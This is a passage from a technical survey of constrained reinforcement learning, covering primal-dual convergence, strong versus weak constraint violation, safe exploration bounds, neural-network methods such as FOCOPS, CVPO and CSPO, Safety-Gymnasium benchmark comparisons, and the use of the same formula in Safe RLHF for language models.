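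Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, found the same behaviour when they ran NPG-PD on a problem with one state, two actions and a constraint. Müller and colleagues saw it in randomly generated problems with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They deliberately made the reward and constraint conflict, because a random constraint is usually easy to satisfy. The standard primal-dual method kept breaking the constraint throughout their runs. A larger learning rate made the swings faster but no smaller. The same happens in the continuous model, where scaling both step sizes changes only the speed of the cycles.

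### Two ways to add up violations

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta drew attention to this problem in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020). The usual measure, now called weak violation, is the sum of V_c(π_t) − b over all rounds, so a very safe round can offset an unsafe one. Strong violation, which some papers call "hard" violation, is the sum of max(0, V_c(π_t) − b), so it counts only the amounts over the limit. Regret has the same two versions. In weak regret, a policy that earns more reward than π* by breaking the limit can offset one that earns less, while strong regret counts only the shortfalls.

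In the continuous model, the rate at which λ rises equals the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. The overshoots in one lap therefore add up to the rise in λ, which is 1.2, and the undershoots add up to −1.2. After n laps, the weak violation is zero and the strong violation is 1.2n. In the 100-round run, the weak violation is about 2 and the strong violation is about 21.

Readers cannot always tell from a guarantee's name which measure it uses. In their work on strict feasibility, for example, Liu and colleagues measure violation during learning by the weak sum.

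A bound on strong violation limits the number of bad episodes. As Müller and colleagues point out, if the strong violation over K episodes is at most K^a, then at most K^a/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. For any a below 1, the share of such episodes shrinks to zero as K grows. A bound on weak violation, by contrast, allows the agent to be unsafe in half of all episodes.

Neither bound determines whether the final policy is safe, because one very unsafe policy at the end adds only a fixed amount to either sum. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the last iterate as a separate question. A last-iterate guarantee bounds the reward gap and excess cost of the final policy. It does not ensure safety during training, since an agent can reach a safe policy after a long and dangerous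 training run.

Instead of using the last policy, the designer could keep all the policies and draw one before each run. Lu and colleagues object that this mixture takes a lot of memory and that any single policy in it may break the limit badly. Averaging the parameters of the stored policies saves memory, but Tran and colleagues note that the mixture's guarantee does not apply to the resulting policy.

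### Damping the cycle with regularisation

One repair adds an entropy bonus to the policy's objective and a penalty on large multipliers. Ding and colleagues proposed it in their work on last iterates, and Müller and colleagues extended it to several constraints. For the robot, the motion becomes

z′ = 0.6 − λ − τz and λ′ = p − 0.4 − τλ.

The new terms pull z and λ towards zero. With τ = 0.05, each full oscillation is roughly half as wide as the last, and the robot settles at p ≈ 0.431 and λ ≈ 0.614.

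That is 0.031 above the limit, and more training does not remove the excess. The multiplier can stay constant only if the excess cost balances the pull towards zero, so the excess must equal τλ = 0.05 × 0.614 ≈ 0.031.

The designer can shrink τ, which reduces the excess proportionally but also weakens the damping. Finite steps push the robot away from the resting point, so the step size has to shrink too. Near that point, the robot settles only if the step size is below about 8τ, or 0.4 for τ = 0.05. The number of rounds it needs then grows roughly as 1/τ². Alternatively, the designer can keep τ and tighten the limit used in the multiplier's update. With a limit of 0.369 instead of 0.4, the robot settles at a cost of 0.400.

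The proof for larger problems tracks the same quantity as the robot example, but measures it from the regularised optimum. The KL distance is averaged over the states that the regularised optimal policy visits. With exact Q-values and step size η, Müller and colleagues show that this quantity shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ per round until it reaches a floor proportional to η/τ. The earlier method of Ding and colleagues kept every action's probability above a minimum, so it had to solve a small optimisation problem in every round. The new method needs only the softmax formula.

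Their rate is very slow, requiring on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ rounds to reach an error of ε. Tran and colleagues attribute much of this slowness to one step of the proof, which needs a cap on the multiplier that grows as 1/ε and therefore a τ as small as ε². They instead use a fixed cap, large enough that the regularised multiplier never reaches it. The regularised optimum then exceeds the limit by at most τ times its multiplier, as for the robot, so τ can be proportional to ε.

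### Damping it by looking ahead

Optimistic methods replace the current gradient by a prediction of the next one, typically twice the current gradient minus the previous one. The robot's policy update is then

z_{t+1} = z_t + η [ 2(0.6 − λ_t) − (0.6 − λ_{t−1}) ],

and the multiplier's update changes in the same way. If λ is rising, the robot starts to slow down before λ reaches 0.6. With η = 0.1, each lap near the optimum is about 14% narrower than the one before, instead of 17% wider. There is no τ, so the robot ends at the true optimum, with no excess cost.

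Ding and colleagues prove that their optimistic method converges at a linear rate, but Lu and colleagues note that the constants in that rate can be unbounded. *ReLOAD* (2023) proves last-iterate convergence for an optimistic method with any step size below 1/2, but gives no rate. According to Müller and colleagues, the proof applies to an idealised version whose updates nobody can compute efficiently. *ReLOAD* also tests the shortcut of training an ordinary agent on the reward minus the optimal multiplier times the cost. The shortcut does worse than the full method, as one would expect from the robot's tie at λ = 0.6.

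Lu and colleagues instead start from a double loop like that of Gladin and colleagues, limit the inner loop to a fixed number of updates, k, and prove a rate of 1/ε^(2+3/2^k). The exponent is 3.5 with one inner update and about 2.4 with three. The result requires solving the first inner problem accurately, and the algorithm computes its final policy from the final λ in an extra run of updates.

The table compares the number of policy updates needed to bring both the reward gap and the excess cost of the last policy down to ε, given exact Q-values. The counts leave out logarithms and other factors. "Full coverage" means the agent may start in any state.

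| Method | Policy updates | Constraints | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | 1/ε⁶ | One | Full coverage, minimum action probabilities |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | log(1/ε) | One | Full coverage, possibly unbounded constants |
| *ReLOAD* | No rate | Several | Idealised updates |
| Müller and colleagues | 1/ε¹⁰ | Several | Episodes of fixed length |
| Lu and colleagues, one inner update | 1/ε^3.5 | Several | Accurate first solution |
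| Lu and colleagues, full inner loop | 1/ε² | Several | Accurate solution for every λ |

For ε = 0.1, the rate of Müller and colleagues gives ten billion updates, and the 1/ε^3.5 rate gives about 3,200. Both figures are upper bounds with the constants left out, so they are a better measure of progress in the proofs than of how long the algorithms would take.

### Learning in an unknown environment

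An agent that doesn't know the environment must also explore. The standard approach is to overestimate the reward and underestimate the cost of actions the agent has rarely tried, so that it tries them. (This is also called optimism, but is unrelated to predicting gradients.) Exploring this way leads to constraint violations, and Müller and colleagues note that some are unavoidable without prior knowledge, because the agent cannot know that an action is unsafe before anyone has tried it.

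Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta showed that strong regret and strong violation can both grow as slowly as √K over K episodes. The algorithm that achieves this solves a linear program over occupancy measures in every episode, which is impractical for large problems. For their primal-dual algorithm, which uses the softmax update, they could bound only the weak versions and left the strong ones as an open question.

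Müller and colleagues gave the first positive answer for a primal-dual method, using regularised updates and proving a bound of order K^0.93 for both. This is barely a guarantee in practice, because, leaving out constants, it ensures an average overshoot of 0.1 only after about 10¹⁴ episodes, compared with 100 for a √K bound. They chose the settings for their simulations by hand, since the theorem's settings would have needed too many episodes to show a benefit. With the hand-chosen settings, the regularised method converged and its strong regret levelled off, while the standard method did better on weak regret.

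### A multiplier with only two values

*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) achieves strong regret and strong violation of order √K without a linear program or regularisation. Its multiplier is zero if the current policy's estimated cost is within the limit and (H+1)/ρ otherwise, where H is the number of steps in an episode and ρ is the largest slack of any policy. This resembles CRPO's switching, except that the score includes the reward in every round. The policy update is a form of exponential weights with exploration bonuses.

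In the robot example, H = 1 and ρ = 0.4, so the high value of λ is 5. A policy that exceeds the limit by e earns at most 0.6e more reward than π* but incurs a penalty of 5e, so its weighted score is at least 4.4e below that of π*. A policy within the limit has λ = 0, and it also cannot score higher than π*. The gap in weighted score is therefore never negative, so gaps from different rounds cannot cancel, and a bound on their sum also bounds strong violation and strong regret.

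The square-root argument for repeated softmax updates gives that bound, because it holds no matter how the multiplier changes. With two actions, exact costs and 1,000 rounds, the average gap is at most 0.22, so the average overshoot is at most 0.22/4.4 = 0.05. By the same reasoning, ρ cancels out of the general bound on strong violation, but it remains in the bound on regret.

The algorithm requires the value of ρ, or at least a lower bound on it. It also has no last-iterate guarantee, and there is no obvious reason why a policy that reacts to a multiplier jumping between 0 and 5 would converge.

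### A safety margin that shrinks over time

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, combine regularisation with a tightened limit. In episode t, their algorithm FlexDOME uses a regularisation strength of t^(−1/6) and a safety margin that shrinks at the same rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. The excess cost in an episode is then at most

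(error from not having settled) + (bias from regularisation) − (safety margin),

or zero if this is negative. Because the margin shrinks no faster than the two errors, it eventually covers both, and from then on the agent stops breaking the limit. Its strong violation stays constant up to logarithmic factors however long it trains. The margins cost reward, however, and since they add up to about K^(5/6) over K episodes, so does the strong regret.

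A constant number can still be very large. The proof assumes nothing about the early episodes, whose number is proportional to (H³C)³ times a logarithmic factor, where C depends on the size of the problem. For H = 5 and C = 1, (H³C)³ alone is about two million.

The experiments used 20 states, 5 actions, 5 steps and 5 random seeds. FlexDOME kept its violations close to zero, while the standard primal-dual method and an earlier regularised method, UOpt-RPGPD, kept accumulating them. UOpt-RPGPD got slightly more reward when the limit was fixed. Without regularisation, FlexDOME oscillated again. Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because it was too cautious, so the results support combining regularisation with a small margin but don't test the schedule from the theorem.

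### When exploration or changing rewards add to the bill

An agent may also follow one policy while it gathers data and return another. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to learn the features of their environment and therefore take random actions with probability k^(−q) in episode k. If only the returned policies count, constant exploration (q = 0) gives the best bound, with a strong violation of order √K over K episodes. Counting the exploratory actions adds a term of order K^(1−q), which is linear in K when q = 0. The best compromise is q = 1/8, where both regret and strong violation are of order K^(7/8). This bound is more relevant to training in the real world, because a robot's collisions matter even if they happen during exploration.

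Rewards can also change between episodes in ways that no probability distribution describes, for example when users' preferences change. In *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) proved the first sublinear bounds, of order K^(3/4) for weak regret and weak violation, for large problems described by features. They too pull the multiplier towards zero in every update, here to keep it from growing too large. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) improves both rates to √K and gives a variant with the same rate for strong violation. The variant's multiplier update adds up only the positive estimated violations, so a very safe episode cannot offset violations in later ones.

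### Never breaking the limit

An agent that already knows a safe policy can stay within the limit from the first episode. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents such a method, DOPE+, in which the agent starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is known and below the limit. It follows the baseline until it has enough data to consider other policies. It then adds a margin to the estimated cost of every action, with a larger margin for actions it has tried less often, and chooses the most rewarding policy that meets the limit with these margins included. If the margins are large enough to cover all estimation errors, the policy's true cost is also within the limit.

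The robot can explore safely even before it has any data. If "always slow" costs 0 and no action can cost more than 1, then going fast with probability 0.4 has an expected cost of at most 0.4. If the only known safe policy had a cost of 0.39, the robot could try an unknown action with a probability of at most 0.01/0.61, or about 1.6%. The margin between the limit and the baseline's cost therefore determines how quickly the agent can learn, and it appears in the denominator of the regret bounds. For DOPE+, the regret is at most of order

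H^2.5 √(S²AK) / (b − b₀),

with S states, A actions and a baseline cost of b₀. The method before it, DOPE, had H³ in place of H^2.5, so for episodes of 100 steps the new bound is ten times smaller. The gain comes from smaller surcharges, which depend on how much future values vary and not on the largest value they could take.

With high probability, every policy the agent follows keeps its expected cost within the limit. None of them can then earn more expected reward than π*, so weak and strong regret are the same. "Zero violation" still refers to expected cost, so the cost of a single episode can exceed the limit.

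The margin of the known policy can be much smaller than the largest margin any policy achieves. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) treats the two margins separately and gives its agent only the first. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study agents with several rewards and less prior knowledge. If the agent is given a safe policy but not its cost, it can estimate the cost cautiously and still avoid all violations. If it is given neither, it must first search for a safe policy, and the total violation is then at most a constant that does not depend on the number of episodes.

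The table gives the bounds for K episodes in an unknown environment, leaving out logarithms and all factors other than K and ε. A dash means the work gives no such bound. The episode counts for the last policy come from Tran and colleagues, who list them for problems with a separate entry for every state and action.

| Method | Regret | Strong violation | Episodes until the last policy is within ε | Main requirement |
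|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, linear programming | √K, strong | √K | – | A linear program in every episode |
| *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, primal-dual | √K, weak | – | – | Some policy with slack |
| Müller and colleagues | K^0.93, strong | K^0.93 | 1/ε¹⁴ | Some policy with slack |
| Stradi and colleagues | √K, strong | √K | – | Known size of the largest slack |
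| Zuo and colleagues, FlexDOME | K^(5/6), strong | Constant | 1/ε⁶ | Some policy with slack |
| Tran and colleagues, reusing old data | – | – | 1/ε⁶ | Some policy with slack |
| *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* | √K, weak | √K | – | Known features |
| Yu and colleagues, DOPE+ | √K | Zero | – | A known safe policy and its cost |

Any learner needs at least about 1/ε² episodes to guarantee a final policy within ε, so even the best last-iterate bounds in the table may be far from optimal. For ε = 0.1, this minimum is about 100 episodes, compared with about a million under the best bounds in the table.

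## How do the updates work with neural networks, and which methods do best in tests?

Most of the guarantees so far apply to a table with an entry for every state and action. A simulated walking robot has continuous joint positions and motor torques, so it needs neural networks for its policy and its two Q-values. With these networks, the agent usually cannot compute the normalising sum Z or store the updated policy exactly. A separate network, the cost critic, estimates the cost Q-value, and its errors can make the agent unsafe.

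### How errors in the cost critic affect safety

Benchmarks usually limit the plain sum of costs over an episode, while the critic estimates a discounted sum. If a total cost of 25 is spread evenly over 1,000 steps, the cost per step is 0.025 and the discounted cost is about 2.5 for γ = 0.99. If the critic's estimates are all too low by 1, they therefore miss a cost of about 10 per episode, which is 40% of a limit of 25.

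Such an error does more harm in some algorithms than in others. Suppose the critic estimates the cost of going fast at 0.8, when the true cost is 1. An algorithm that uses the critic to check the delivery robot's limit of 0.4 lets it go fast half the time, because 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, but the true cost is then 0.5. An algorithm that adjusts a multiplier using the costs it observes still averages a true cost of 0.4, because its multiplier hovers around 0.75 instead of 0.6. Even then, errors in the critic can mislead the agent about which actions cause the cost.

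Good estimates are harder to get from old data. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022) tested Lagrangian methods in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and found that those that reused experience from earlier policies kept within the cost limit less well than those that used only fresh data. They call better estimates of future violations an important topic for further work.

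One safeguard is to let the critic learn faster than the policy and the multiplier. Panda and Bhatnagar (2023), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic…*, study agents that do this and update the multiplier slowest. For long-run average costs and a critic that is linear in given features, they prove that about 1/ε^2.5 samples bring the squared gradient of the Lagrangian down to ε, though a small gradient does not guarantee a good policy. Earlier work had found the same rate for problems without constraints.

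### FOCOPS: fitting a network to the softmax update

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, split the problem into two steps. Their method, FOCOPS, first works out the best next policy without regard to what the network can represent, then fits the network to it. The best next policy maximises the average reward advantage, subject to a limit on its predicted cost and a cap δ on its average KL divergence from the current policy π_k. If π_k is within the cost limit, the solution is

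π*(a|s) = π_k(a|s) exp(α[A_r(s,a) − λA_c(s,a)]) / Z(s).

This is the softmax update, with the two constraints determining α and λ. (Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ for α, and ν for λ.)

Finding the exact α and λ would require computing Z in every state, which is impractical. FOCOPS therefore fixes α at a value the designer finds by trial. It updates λ as NPG-PD does, by adding a step size times the excess cost, so in practice it is a Lagrangian method with an accumulating multiplier. It also keeps λ between 0 and a cap, which is 2 in the main experiments.

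To fit the network, the agent minimises KL(π_θ‖π*), where θ stands for the network's weights. Substituting the formula for π* gives

KL(π_θ‖π*) = KL(π_θ‖π_k) + log Z(s) − α Σ_a π_θ(a|s) [A_r(s,a) − λA_c(s,a)].

Log Z does not depend on θ, so it drops out of the gradient. The agent can estimate the remaining sum from actions that the old policy took, weighting each by π_θ(a|s)/π_k(a|s). Apart from log Z and a factor of −1/α, the right-hand side is the average score minus a KL penalty, which is the objective that produced the softmax update. FOCOPS maximises the same objective, but only over policies the network can represent.

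The estimates are reliable only near the old policy, so the agent ignores states where the KL divergence exceeds δ and ends the round when the average divergence exceeds δ. The theoretical bound on how far π* can exceed the cost limit is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.02, it allows an excess of almost 2,000 times the largest expected cost advantage in any state. The bound applies only to π*, not to the network that approximates it.

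### CVPO: weighting sampled actions

Constrained variational policy optimization (CVPO), the method of Liu and colleagues, estimates Z instead of eliminating it. The agent takes a batch of states from its stored experience and samples several actions in each from its current policy. It gives every sampled action a weight proportional to

exp([Q_r(s,a) − λQ_c(s,a)] / η),

where η plays the part of 1/α. Dividing by the sum of the weights in each state makes them add up to one.

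CVPO has no accumulating multiplier. In every round it computes λ and η afresh by minimising

λb + ηε + η × average over states of log [ average over sampled actions of exp((Q_r − λQ_c)/η) ],

where ε is a cap on the KL divergence. The logarithm is an estimate of log Z. The function is convex, so a standard solver can find its minimum. Its slope with respect to λ is b minus the cost of the reweighted actions, so at the minimum either this cost equals the limit or λ is zero.

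If the delivery robot starts with 50% of the weight on going fast and η stays at 1, the solution is λ ≈ 1.005, which lowers that weight to 40%. If it starts at 30%, λ is 0.16 and the weight rises to 40%. NPG-PD would need many rounds to change λ that much. However, CVPO checks the limit with the critic's Q_c, so the kind of error described above can affect it.

The agent then uses ordinary supervised learning to train its network to make the heavily weighted actions more likely. A second, smaller KL cap limits how far the network moves, which keeps the old policy within reach of the next round's reweighting. If the old policy met the cost limit, one bad fit therefore does not leave the agent without a safe solution. The policy it follows in the meantime can still exceed the cost limit.

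Fitting can also go wrong when two actions are equally good. Suppose a robot can steer 30° left or 30° right around an obstacle. Both actions get large weights, but the bell curve that makes them most likely is centred straight ahead. FOCOPS measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which favours a narrow bell curve around one of the two good actions. CVPO's second KL cap slows the drift towards the middle but doesn't change where it ends.

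Liu and colleagues tested their method, CVPO, on five robot tasks with ten random seeds and found that it kept to the cost limit better than most of the other methods. It accumulated 100 to 1,000 times less cost than methods that use only fresh data while reaching the same reward. After convergence, at least three-quarters of its measured costs were below the limit. CVPO's optimisation problem limits only the average cost over states, so Liu and colleagues' conclusion that it satisfies the constraint state by state does not follow.

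### PPO-Lagrangian: clipping instead of a closed form

PPO-Lagrangian takes gradient steps on the objective of proximal policy optimization (PPO), without computing a target policy. This objective multiplies each sampled action's advantage by the ratio π_θ(a|s)/π_k(a|s). PPO clips the ratio, typically at 0.8 and 1.2, so raising a good action's probability by more than 20%, or lowering a bad one's by more than 20%, doesn't improve the objective further.

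The Lagrangian version subtracts λ times the excess cost and updates λ from observed costs. (The formula in the appendix by Zhang and colleagues adds the cost term, which would reward violations and must be a slip.)

Clipping treats large and small advantages more alike than the softmax update does. If the robot scores by reward and starts at 50/50, enough gradient steps raise its probability of going fast to 60%, where clipping removes the incentive to go further. This happens whether going fast earns 1 or 0.46, with going slow earning 0.4 in both cases. With α = 1, the softmax update gives 65% in the first case and 51.5% in the second. In practice, PPO takes a limited number of gradient steps on each batch, so the size of the advantage still matters somewhat.

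### CSPO: reacting to the current violation

An accumulating multiplier is often too small when a violation begins and too large when it ends. *CSPO* compensates with a term that depends on the current violation. If the cost were a linear function of the network's weights, the smallest change that removed an excess of V_c − b would have length (V_c − b)/‖∇V_c‖, where ∇V_c is the cost's gradient. CSPO aims to remove a fraction f of the excess. While the cost is above the limit, it replaces λ by

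λ_eff = λ + f (V_c − b) / ‖∇V_c‖².

The extra term is zero when the cost is within the limit, so the correction doesn't change which solutions of the constrained problem meet the standard first-order conditions for an optimum.

In the third round of the NPG-PD run, the robot went fast 84% of the time, but λ was only 0.08. With the log-odds as the policy's parameter and f = 0.3, λ_eff would be about 7.4, and the robot would slow down immediately. Once its cost was back within the limit, λ_eff would equal the accumulated λ.

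CPPO-PID, an older method, also responds to the current violation. Its multiplier is a weighted sum of the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and any recent increase in the excess. An ordinary Lagrangian method uses only the accumulated part. CSPO adds scaling by the gradient, which makes the correction stronger where changes in the policy have little effect on the cost.

This scaling depends on a good gradient estimate, which is hard to get when costs are rare or change abruptly. Random noise increases the average squared length of an estimated gradient, so it tends to make the correction too weak. CSPO clips and smooths the scaling factor to limit these problems. The theory proves convergence only to a point where the gradient is small.

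### When the real environment differs from the simulator

A policy that barely meets the cost limit in a simulator may exceed it on a real robot because friction or motor strength differs slightly. Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, train the agent against an opponent that changes the transition probabilities within a given range. Mirror descent updates the agent to increase the Lagrangian and the opponent to decrease it.

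The agent's update is the earlier softmax rule with a reference policy, where the reference is the agent's own policy at the start of the round. With the step size that Bossens and Nitanda choose, every update within round k is

π_new(a|s) = π_k(a|s) exp(αQ(s,a)) / Z(s),

where Q combines reward and cost and comes from the latest policy. Because the reference moves along with the agent, it does not bias the final policy as a permanent entropy bonus would. The weight on cost also includes the current constraint value as well as the accumulated multiplier, much as in CPPO-PID and CSPO.

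With exact values, the error shrinks as 1/T, and with estimates from T samples, it shrinks as 1/T^(1/3). The proof assumes that for each possible set of transition probabilities, some policy meets the constraints by some margin. The duality gap is then zero for each set on its own. The gap can still be positive when one policy has to work for all the sets, as in the example of an agent whose worst cases for reward and cost differ.

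For neural networks, Bossens and Nitanda replace the exact update with gradient steps. This version did significantly better than robust variants of PPO-Lagrangian, on average and in the worst case. However, the test score combined return with a penalty for violations, so a higher score could come from more reward or less cost.

### What other researchers found

FOCOPS, CVPO and CSPO each did best overall in their inventors' own tests, as did CRPO, PCRPO, ESPO and SB-TRPO in the tests described earlier. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) provide a more neutral comparison in *OmniSafe*, a software library that implements dozens of safe reinforcement-learning methods. Some of its developers had helped invent CUP, but not the other seven constrained methods discussed here.

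Each method was trained for 10 million steps on 14 tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, with a cost limit of 25. Six tasks limit the speed of a walking or swimming robot, and in the other eight a robot must reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average cost was within the limit, and the results for the easier version of Point Button, one of the navigation tasks.

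| Method | Speed tasks within limit | Navigation tasks within limit | Point Button: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 4.6, 20.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 of 6 | 2 of 8 | 6.9, 31.2 |
| FOCOPS | 5 of 6 | 1 of 8 | 5.9, 38.2 |
| CUP | 6 of 6 | 1 of 8 | 3.5, 39.6 |
| P3O | 4 of 6 | 0 of 8 | −0.3, 52.9 |

CUP did best on the speed tasks by this count, but its average cost on navigation reached 174. With three more methods included (CPO, PCPO and RCPO), only 10 of the 64 navigation results were within the limit. The results also varied widely. On the easier Car Goal task, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was 21.7 with a standard deviation of 32, so an average within the limit is weak evidence that any single result was.

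*CSPO* provides a second comparison of older methods, on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five random seeds, again with 10 million training steps and a cost limit of 25. All eleven baselines ran in the OmniSafe library. CSPO stayed within the limit on all nine tasks, and on each of the four navigation tasks it had the highest return of the methods within the limit. On the HalfCheetah speed task, FOCOPS had a return of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3, compared with 2,008 at a cost of 15.5 for CSPO.

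Neither comparison shows that methods with a multiplier are generally better or worse than methods without one. EPO, which adds an adaptive penalty to the reward objective, stayed within the cost limit on eight of the nine tasks and exceeded it by only 0.2 on the ninth, but it got less reward than PPO-Lagrangian on seven. IPO, which also uses a penalty instead of a multiplier, stayed within the limit on only one task, compared with five for PPO-Lagrangian. The eleven baselines did not include CRPO or CVPO.

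### Why the rankings change

The ranking of PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS on Humanoid, a walking robot with a speed constraint, depends on who ran the test.

| Test | Cost limit | PPO-Lagrangian: return, cost | FOCOPS: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, ten seeds | 20.14 | 471, 18.9 | 4,530, 18.6 |
| Ji and colleagues | 25 | 6,624, 5.9 | 6,489, 13.9 |
| *CSPO*, five seeds | 25 | 6,415, 25.5 | 5,296, 26.7 |

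In the first test FOCOPS earned almost ten times as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian, but in the other two PPO-Lagrangian earned more. The first test used a different measure of cost and different code, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. Batch size may be part of the reason, since Zhang and colleagues collected 2,048 steps per batch on these tasks, while the *CSPO* runs collected 20,000 per epoch. When Zhang and colleagues used batches of 50,000 on a different task, walking in a circle, PPO-Lagrangian came within about 7% of FOCOPS with the Humanoid robot but was still a third behind with the Ant robot.

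Even tests with the same library, cost limit and number of training steps can give different results. On HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 2,946 at a cost of 3.4 in the tests by Ji and colleagues, but 1,841 at a cost of 24.6 in those for *CSPO*. CUP's cost on Ant was 18.3 in the first set and 26.6 in the second, so it met the limit only in the first. Differences this large make small leads in any single table hard to trust.

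Results also depend on the type of task. In the *CSPO* tests, CPPO-PID had higher returns than PPO-Lagrangian on all five speed tasks, although the difference on Humanoid was tiny. It had lower returns on all four navigation tasks, including 6.2 against 27.7 on Car Goal. FOCOPS exceeded the cost limit on Car Goal and Point Goal in both sets of tests, with costs between 30 and 34. Its cap on λ could explain this if these tasks need a higher weight on cost, but this is only a guess because neither set of results includes the values of λ.

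Tuning the multiplier also affects results. *CSPO* reports that PPO-Lagrangian often became too cautious when λ started at 0.1, while small starting values could lead to long violations or oscillations. CSPO was less sensitive to the starting value and to the multiplier's learning rate, but it has its own setting to tune, the fraction f, which was 0.85 for the speed tasks and 0.3 for navigation. A rule that adjusts f automatically gave similar safety but did not consistently improve the reward. For FOCOPS, Zhang and colleagues found that removing the cap on λ reduced performance by only 0.3% on average, and that values of α other than the best one reduced it by 7.4%. These figures come from the speed tasks, so the cap could still cause trouble in navigation.

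Some leads depend on how the researchers count violations. On Car Goal, PPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more reward than CSPO (27.7 against 27.1), but the comparison treats it as a failure because its cost of 26.8 was over the limit. The confidence interval for that cost, ± 2.0, includes the limit. The *CSPO* results are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the values and can hide occasional periods of very high cost.

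Measures of recovery have a similar problem. On Ant, CSPO took about 5 epochs on average to return to the limit, and PPO-Lagrangian took about 14. Yet each spent about 122 epochs above the limit, so CSPO's violations were shorter but more frequent. On Point Goal, CSPO recovered faster (3 epochs against 7) and spent fewer epochs above the limit (about 66 against 112).

The choice of cost limit can also change how the methods rank. CPO exceeded the limit of 25 on all eight navigation tasks in Ji and colleagues' tests, but it was the safer method on both Goal tasks in the SB-TRPO tests, where the limit was zero. Zhang and colleagues tried FOCOPS at three limits, set at 25%, 50% and 75% of an unconstrained agent's cost, and it learned to stay within all three. *CSPO* includes a similar test on Point Goal. Both tests varied the limit only for the inventors' own method, so they don't show how the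 rankings would change.

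## How is the same formula used to fine-tune language models?

A language model is also a policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a second network learns from these comparisons to score responses, and the language model learns to write responses that score well. If people judge helpfulness and harm separately, each response has two scores, and the developer again has to weigh one against the other.

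### A whole response as one action

The state is the prompt x and the action is the whole response y. Nothing follows the response, so the reward Q-value is the score r(x,y) from a reward model for helpfulness, and the cost Q-value is the score c(x,y) from a cost model for harm. Unlike a robot's Q-values, these scores do not change when the policy changes.

The usual goal is to maximise the average of r minus β times KL(π‖π_ref), while keeping the average of c at or below b. Here π_ref is the original model. The penalty keeps the new model's language fluent and makes it harder to exploit mistakes in the reward model. For a fixed λ, this is the objective that produced the softmax update, with π_ref in place of the old policy and β in place of 1/α. The solution is therefore

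π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp([r(x,y) − λc(x,y)]/β) / Z_λ(x),

where Z_λ(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp([r(x,y) − λc(x,y)]/β) over all responses. Because π_ref stays fixed, one exact update reaches the optimum for that λ.

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked door, and only three responses are possible. Full lock-picking instructions have r = 2 and c = 2, careful advice has r = 1 and c = −1, and a refusal has r = −1 and c = −2. A negative cost means the response is safe. The original model chooses these responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, respectively, and β = 1.

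| λ | Instructions | Careful advice | Refusal | Average cost | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 18% | 2% | 1.40 | 4.58 |
| 0.637 | 36% | 54% | 9% | 0 | 2.84 |
| 1 | 15% | 68% | 17% | −0.71 | 3.26 |

Like the robot's entropy bonus, the KL penalty lets a fixed weight meet the limit exactly.

Nobody can compute Z for real responses, because it is a sum over every possible response. A model that chooses among 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) can generate about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens. It also generates one token at a time, so computing the exact probability of the next token would require a sum over every possible continuation. Developers avoid these sums by using policy gradients, comparing responses in pairs, or sampling.

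### Safe RLHF: learning λ during training

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) applied constrained reinforcement learning to RLHF, using a form of PPO-Lagrangian. As in FOCOPS, log Z drops out of the gradient, so training needs only sampled responses and their scores.

Both score models are trained on the assumption that people prefer response y₁ to y₀ with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₀)), where σ(t) = 1/(1+e^(−t)). A response that scores 1 point higher than another is therefore preferred 73% of the time. These comparisons determine only the differences between scores, but a cost limit requires a meaningful zero. Annotators therefore also labelled each response as safe or harmful, checking 14 categories of harm, and the cost model was trained to score safe responses below zero and harmful ones above it.

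Judging helpfulness and safety separately made the annotators' task easier. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. From the second round, they added prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. The share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer the final model to the original about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

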